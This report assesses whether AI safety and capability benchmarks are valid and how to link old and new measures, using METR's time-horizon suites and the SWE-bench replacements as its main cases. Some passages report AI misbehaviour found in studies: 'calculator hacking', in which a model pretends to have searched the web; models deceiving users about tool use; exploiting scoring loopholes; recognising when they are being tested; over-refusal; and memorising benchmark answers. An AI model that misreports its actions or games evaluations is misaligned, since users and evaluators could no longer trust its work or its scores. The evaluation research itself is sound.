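Desai and colleagues based their finding about scoring formats on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. When they divided the formats into multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with an AI judge, the coefficient for predicting agreement between two benchmarks was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

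This comparison is weaker evidence against AI judges than it looks. According to the paper's list of judges, only refusal benchmarks used one, so it is hard to separate the effect of using an AI judge from the effect of testing refusal. A cleaner test would score the same refusal answers in several ways.

Desai and colleagues applied what they call a relabelling test to BBQ-accuracy. They averaged the strength of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted the same average for other bias benchmarks. A positive result means the benchmark fits better under "reasoning", and BBQ-accuracy scored 0.15, as reported earlier. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, scored 0.14 in favour of "knowledge". It asks a model to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and sex, so a model that knows more about real inequality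 may look less fair.

Desai and colleagues tried the relabelling test on OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The results ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, strongly favouring the benchmark's existing label, so the test doesn't favour a capability label for every safety benchmark.

Safety tests can be well made and still agree only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that needn't rise and fall together. They also note that what counts as safe can depend on the user and the setting. A new test that correlates weakly with the old one may be measuring a different part of the same problem. Its developers would have a stronger case if they said in advance which part it measures and which of the old test's rankings they expect to change.

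A benchmark that reports one overall score may measure several different tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that produces one such score, using 81 AI models' answers to 398 items. It compared statistical models that assume a single tendency to refuse with one that assumes three: refusing direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-tendency model predicted held-back answers better, with an error (log-loss) of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best single-tendency model.

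Two AI models with the same HarmBench score could differ in how readily they help with a direct request for a weapon. A successor that covers only direct requests could produce different results from HarmBench without either test being wrong.

### Separation from unrelated measures

Safety tests can also agree only because more capable models do better on all of them. Such tests may lack discriminant validity, which means correlating less strongly with tests of different things than with tests of the same thing. Ren and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 with *Safetywashing*, which found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could appear to improve safety on such a benchmark merely by training a more capable model.

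Desai and colleagues found some support for this in their newer data. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those benchmarks.

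Over-refusal benchmarks meet this standard. Researchers created them to catch models that refuse harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks would miss or even reward. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating the two as measures of separate abilities also improved prediction more for this pairing than for any other, by 0.062.

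A correlation with capability doesn't by itself disqualify a safety test. An agent may need skill to recognise a malicious instruction in an email, so a more skilful agent may be safer. But the new test should add information that a capability score doesn't. Wang and colleagues checked this for AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After adjusting for two knowledge tests, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence about safety in general.

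The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of questions. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the knowledge test MMLU, but the share of safe records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. The lower correlation doesn't necessarily make the second score better, since a model could get full marks on it by calling every record safe.

### Replication by outsiders

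A new benchmark's makers choose the models, prompts and settings for its first results, so it helps if someone else can get similar results. Desai and colleagues compared some of their scores with those from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results, for the 14 benchmarks and three models that overlapped. The average rank correlation was 0.74 for ten benchmarks and 0.25 for the other four, which they dropped for formatting problems. Both figures are rough because they come from ranking only three models.

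The cause was sometimes trivial. Desai and colleagues told models to answer bAbI, one of the four tests, with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north" for a route. Of the models they ran, 47 got all 52 wrong. Someone who saw only the final scores might have mistaken these errors for a lack of ability.

A result found on a few models can disappear when more are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between safety on AgentHarm and correctly recognising safe records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A paper that introduces a new test and compares it with the old one on half a dozen models is therefore weak evidence that the new test is better.

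Outsiders who rerun a test can catch accidental results and choices that made the results look better, but a test that measures the wrong thing may still replicate perfectly. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge with its official code and scorer, always answering "unsafe" still scored higher than five models.

### Prediction of behaviour in use

The most convincing evidence is predictive validity, meaning that results on the test predict what happens when people use the system. Safety tests often lack it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

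*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, named possible conditions, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. On their own, the three AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge, did better than the people using the models. People often gave the models too little information or didn't follow good suggestions.

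The models' scores on matched questions from a medical exam benchmark were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. AI-simulated patients, tested in place of the participants, did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. The participants weren't ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the results are a serious concern for any successor that relies on simulated users, as Petri does.

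In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report how OpenAI compared an old and a new safety measure against models' behaviour after release. The old measure, Challenging Prompts, uses real user prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The new one takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

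The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts on the same categories. One possible reason is that traditional evaluations are easy to recognise as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

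Forecasting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but overall it was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

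OpenAI's staff ran this comparison on OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't fully repeat it without the company's private conversation data. They can use WildChat, a public set of older ChatGPT conversations, but with it the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 63.9% of the time.

The reference standard here is also imperfect. The same AI grader assessed the simulated and the real conversations, so if it misses some kind of deception, the forecast and the outcome will both be too low and still match. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but blind human review of a random sample of the real conversations would also be a useful check.

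A measure of misbehaviour may also be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies for proxies, because a prompt stands in for a risk and a refusal rate stands in for what would happen to people. Halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that it was generally unclear what a safety benchmark's results meant, beyond letting a company say that its product was okay.

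To get closer to real exposure, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content on one benchmark. In WildChat, self-harm made up about 0.05% of queries and sexual content about 5.9%. That gives:

Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about 1 in 90,000 queries

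Sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about 1 in 110 queries

The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The failure rate per request differs by a factor of seven, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The exposure estimate assumes that models fail on real requests as often as on test prompts. It also leaves out severity, although a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of sexual ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels in a principled way.

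A test's predictions are hardest to check for rare, catastrophic harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, under its assumptions, shifting someone's belief towards safety by a factor of two takes 138 test cases if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 13,862 if it is 1 in 10,000. The public benchmarks it considers have at most 2,100 cases. Nobody can responsibly wait for a catastrophe to find out which test predicted it, so researchers have to study intermediate outcomes, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work in biology.

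## How can an old and a new measure be compared on the same systems?

Suppose a developer's last model scored 90% on an old safety test and its next model scores 70% on a new one. The new model may be less safe, or the new test may be harder. To find out, someone has to run both tests on the same AI systems and work out how the scores relate, which is called a bridging study.

### Designing the study

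In another example using HarmCheck, the invented refusal test, its makers have written a successor with harder requests and want to connect the two sets of scores.

Researchers comparing two measures begin by choosing models that range from weak to strong, because saturated scores on HarmCheck can't predict scores on its successor. The models should also come from several developers, because one company's training may help more on one test than on the other. The makers of a new test sometimes use models to write it, as happened with ART's replacement. Those models are a poor choice for the comparison because they will tend to do worse on the new test than equally safe models.

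The makers then run both tests on each model, using the same model version, settings and safeguards. They repeat the runs to measure how much a score varies by chance. If they have also replaced the software that runs the tests, they should try the old tasks on the new software before adding the new tasks. Otherwise, they could mistake low scores caused by a software bug for a sign that the new test is harder.

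Evaluators who have scored the same systems on both measures can estimate a formula for converting one score into the other. They should keep publishing both series for a while, mark which figures they measured and which they converted, and say where the conversion stops working.

### The linear linking formula

Exam boards have the same problem when they replace one version of an exam with another. The simplest formula they use, linear linking, treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

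(y − M_new) / S_new = (x − M_old) / S_old

Here *x* is a score on the old test, *y* is the equivalent score on the new one, and *M* and *S* are the average and standard deviation on each test. Solving for *y* gives:

y = M_new + (S_new / S_old) × (x − M_old)

Suppose the makers of HarmCheck run both tests on five models:

| Model | HarmCheck (%) | Successor (%) | Successor score from the formula (%) |
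|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 70 |

The five models average 80 on HarmCheck and 50 on the successor, and their standard deviation is twice as large on the successor, so a HarmCheck score *x* converts to *y* = 50 + 2(*x* − 80). A sixth model that scored 86 on HarmCheck and was never tested on the successor gets a converted score of 62. The formula was off by 10 points for two of the five models, so 62 could easily be off by as much.

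The formula is less accurate outside the range of the five models' scores. It converts a HarmCheck score of 50 to −10, which is an impossible score. It also gives 90 to every model with a perfect HarmCheck score, although those models' scores on the successor might differ widely.

Ordinary regression would give a slightly different line. It gives the best guess at what one model would score, but converting a score to the other scale and back doesn't return the original score. In this example, regression converts 90 on HarmCheck to 68 on the successor, and a second regression in the other direction converts 68 to 88. Linear linking converts 90 to 70 and 70 back to 90, so it is better for a published conversion table.

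Both methods assume that the scores lie along a straight line. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so there is no particular reason to expect a straight line between two tests. Exam boards can match percentiles instead because they have thousands of candidates. A bridging study might have only 14 AI systems, too few to estimate a 90th percentile.

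### Linked scores may not be interchangeable

A researcher can apply the formula to any two columns of numbers, even if they measure different things. Children's shoe sizes and vocabulary scores both rise with age, so linking them could give a reasonable average vocabulary score for each shoe size, but a shoe size still couldn't replace a vocabulary test.

Specialists in educational testing set stricter conditions for equating, which means treating scores from two tests as interchangeable. The tests must measure the same thing equally reliably. The conversion between scores must work in both directions and be the same for every group of test takers. Nobody should have a reason to prefer one test to the other. If one test is noisier, a developer whose model is slightly below the pass mark would prefer it, because luck is more likely to push the model's score above the mark.

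A new safety test will often fail these conditions by design, because people usually replace a test for measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly. Suppose HarmCheck contains only direct requests and its successor contains only jailbreaks. The five models' scores on the two tests rise together because careful developers work on both problems. Another developer trains its model to refuse direct requests and ignores jailbreaks. The model scores 90 on HarmCheck, which converts to 70 on the successor, but it would score 35 if it took the successor itself. A company that requires 60 on the successor and accepts converted scores would approve the model.

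For this reason, converted scores are suitable for drawing a long-run chart and unsuitable for approving a particular model.

### METR's move to a larger task suite

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a detailed comparison of this kind in January 2026. METR tests how well AI agents do software work, which bears on how dangerous they could be if they acted without supervision. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an AI can work by itself, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

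To time a task, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The AI model then attempts the task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In the notation of METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

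Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (*h*/*t*) to the power β. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a 30-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. It has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with a set of 228 called TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors, or models could get credit by exploiting loopholes. By those figures, 102 tasks stayed the same.

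The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31 in the new suite, which narrowed the error bars for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the lengths of the new suite's long tasks are less well supported, because people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with six of the 14 in TH1.

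METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It published these changes for seven of them:

| Model | TH1 horizon, minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | +18% |
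| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates are inside the old intervals. The seventh, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, is slightly below its interval.

### Why the trend moved when most estimates stayed within their error bars

AI progress looked faster on TH1.1 than on TH1. The time horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days instead of every 165.

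Each error bar covers only one model's score, but a trend depends on how the scores change relative to each other. Here the weakest models scored lower and the stronger ones higher, which made the trend line steeper even though most of the individual changes were unremarkable.

Linear linking shows how much steeper the trend is on TH1.1 than on TH1. Applying the formula to the base-2 logarithms of the seven pairs of horizons in the table gives a slope of 1.27. One doubling on TH1 therefore corresponds to 1.27 doublings on TH1.1, so a doubling time of 165 days on TH1 becomes 165/1.27, or 130 days, on TH1.1. METR found almost exactly this doubling time, although some of the match is luck because its two trend lines use partly different sets of models. The two suites agree for a model with a horizon of about an hour. TH1.1 tends to give a lower figure than TH1 below that horizon and a higher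 one above it.

A new result that falls within the old confidence interval is also weak evidence that nothing changed. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve, so its width indicates how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so their results should differ by much less than that.

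METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It thinks the new suite is enough of an improvement to justify the change in what is measured. That seems reasonable, but it means the faster trend results partly from METR's choice of tasks, so neither 165 nor 131 days is simply the rate of AI progress.

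The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both versions. Some of this agreement comes from shared data, because METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their TH1 results in both trends. Those three models are at the early end of the chart, where a point has the most influence on the slope.

Readers who see only one of these numbers can easily misread it. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was about seven months; four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. METR published both sets of estimates and the underlying data, so readers can easily clear up the confusion.

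### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed its testing software at the same time. It had used Vivaria, which it built itself in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect, METR ran the TH1 tasks on five models with both programs:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
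| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

For each model, METR ran a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the model's scores with the two programs on each task and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The test compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, and it can detect effects too small to see given the error bars on the horizons.

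GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria than with Inspect. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold (the prompts and tools around a model). Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer with Inspect, but the paired test found no significant difference. A few task results can evidently change a horizon a lot.

METR also compared the programs task by task. Vivaria gave the higher average on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. METR found no pattern among the outliers.

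It then ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. The results for o3 are the most informative, because they can be set beside the earlier ones:

| o3's horizon (minutes) | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new software. If METR had run only the old tasks with the old software and the new tasks with the new software, it would have seen a 27% rise and had no way to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

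The checks support METR's conclusion that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. The software can still matter for an individual model, though, since GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third on identical tasks.

### Choices in the analysis

Changing the statistical method can also produce different horizons from the same task results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The January comparison of TH1 and TH1.1 predates the correction, so the mistake affected both sets of horizons.

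In its note on modelling assumptions, METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With a logistic curve, failures on easy tasks can, oddly, raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply at the long end.

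The choice of tasks mattered more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to a little over seven, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. The drop could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from the five public tasks in one group, which involve optimising machine-learning code, something Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

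The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. When task lengths are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

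Correcting for people's failures has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR times only the people who succeed. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

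The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If one model has a horizon of four minutes and another, two years later, has a horizon of four hours, the horizon has grown 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings. Multiplying both horizons by 2.3 leaves the growth at 60-fold.

This protection disappears if the error grows with task length. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for those tasks too short. If the four-hour horizon should be eight hours and the four-minute one is correct, the growth is 120-fold and the doubling time is 14% shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

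### What a difference in minutes means

The logistic model assumes that multiplying a task's human length by ten makes it harder for an AI by the same amount wherever one starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, *f*, that the data could bend:

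log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of the AI model, and β and *f* are the same for every model. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally difficult for AI regardless of how long they take people. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

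Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's model on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for some of these models, the new estimate was outside METR's 95% interval. The two versions of GPT-4 whose horizons fell most between TH1 and TH1.1 were in that range under TH1. The early end of the post-2023 trend is therefore sensitive to the choice of both tasks and curve.

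Nguyen and Fithian's paper also has an example of scores that are linked but not interchangeable. They rescaled the ability scores, α, with a straight-line formula to match METR's time horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that all the points lie exactly on the line. METR's published horizons were closer to these scores than to the paper's own estimates of time horizons.

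Yet if *f* isn't straight, they argue, the rescaled scores shouldn't be called time horizons. An ability score describes how well a model does across the whole suite. A time horizon also describes how well it does on tasks that take humans a particular time, and that description can be wrong even if the models are ranked correctly. This matters a good deal to someone deciding whether a model can be trusted alone with a four-hour job, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know which of two models is more capable.

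### The second suite, TH2

TH1.1 soon had too few difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it had become really hard to distinguish levels of ability in that range. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

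METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, with a second task suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

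Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks that a program can check automatically, such as coding, progress was still exponential. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks can't show how far this progress carries over to work without a clear right answer, which remains unresolved.

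Joining TH2 to the earlier series is harder than joining TH1.1 to TH1 was. TH2 is needed for models with horizons above 16 hours, but TH1.1 can't measure those models reliably, so a disagreement between the suites would not show which was wrong. The weakest models are also uninformative because they would fail nearly all of the new long tasks. The most useful models for comparing the suites are those in between, perhaps with horizons of one to 16 hours. A line fitted to their results then has to be extended to longer horizons.

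Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relation between human time and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. The curve could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. If it does, a doubling of the horizon on TH2 might represent a much smaller or larger improvement than a doubling on TH1.1. Checking this would require plotting the difficulty of the new tasks against their human completion times, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old ones. Human completion time is also hard to define for open-ended tasks, because there's no agreed point at which they are finished.

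### Continuity and validity

A successful comparison lets people continue an existing series, but it can't make the series more valid, because it won't reveal a fault that both measures share. METR's TH1 and TH1.1 both consist mainly of self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, so even near-perfect agreement between them would not show how AI agents handle vague instructions in a large organisation. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

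The gap could be large. Some forecasters have estimated time horizons for newer models by converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their models' performance in real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

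The formula may well predict what METR's tasks would have shown, and real work may be messier than those tasks, so we can't blame all of this on the conversion. But the converted number would badly mislead someone planning to rely on an AI agent for a day's unsupervised work, however well the two benchmarks correlate.

### Models that are no longer available

A bridging study needs access to old models, but developers withdraw them. This was one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out others because they had been far behind the best models of their time, so new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend, or because it would have had to change its scaffold substantially to run them.

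If a developer has shut a model down, evaluators can't run it on the new tasks and can only convert its old score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is still available, illustrates how imprecise that conversion can be. It had a TH1 horizon of 173 minutes and wasn't among the models in METR's January re-estimate. The formula calculated from the seven models above would put it at about 230 minutes on TH1.1. But the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 175 minutes, and METR measured 214, so an error of a fifth or more would be unsurprising. METR could later run GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the new tasks and replace the estimate with a measurement.

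METR tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn. It hadn't finished moving to Inspect, so it used Vivaria, which means new software can't have caused the early GPT-4's 35% fall. This result is less clean than one from the final setup, but much better than a conversion. Makers of a successor measure could do the same with a draft version whenever a developer announces that it will withdraw a model.

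Models with downloadable weights are safer to use for comparing an old and a new measure, since anyone with a copy can keep running them. METR has tested several, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Even these can become impractical to test. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, but METR left it out of TH1.1 because it would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

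## What happens when an old measure is dropped before its replacement has been checked?

The best-documented case involves SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix faults in real software. Developers mostly cite it to show that their models are good at programming. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company also used it as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks. One of those risks was model autonomy, and a key part of its "Medium" level was the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone.

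In less than two years, OpenAI replaced SWE-bench with an improved version called SWE-bench Verified, abandoned Verified, recommended a third test called SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation after 135 days.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Automated tests hidden from the model then check the result, with one set checking that the fix works and another checking that the rest of the software still works.

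The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally good fix can fail them. In one task, the reported problem was that the software ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove tasks like this. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. That eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI picked 500 of the rest for Verified, which it released in August 2024.

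GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks could have caused the same rise, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty. Those scores rose too, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings so that others could check them. The replacement was careful, but OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training because the code was public.

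### Why OpenAI abandoned Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, and published its findings on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

The company had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

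The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, which it chose because faults were most likely there. Those 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but o3 could solve those reliably, so few of them can have been impossible. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*.

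If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the option. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

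OpenAI looked for contamination more broadly by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal details that the model could only have learned in training. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. In the most convincing example, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix and the line numbers when given little more than a task's ID.

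OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because models had memorised some of the tasks, and it asked other developers to stop as well. It recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can correct past scores for memorisation.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro to fix the weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale is holding back the other 858. Scale took the public tasks from projects whose licences make it legally awkward to use the code in a commercial product, hoping this would keep the code out of training data.

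Scale's experts also kept vague tasks, which OpenAI's reviewers had thrown out, and added a list of requirements to them. Staff then checked that the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time. In Scale's first results, GPT-5 led with 23.3% on Pro, whereas most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Scale took the drop as a sign that Pro measured real ability more accurately.

Before recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI ran its contamination check on it and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. But it reported no audit of Pro's tests, even though faulty tests were one of its two objections to Verified and Pro's tasks also came from the history of real software projects.

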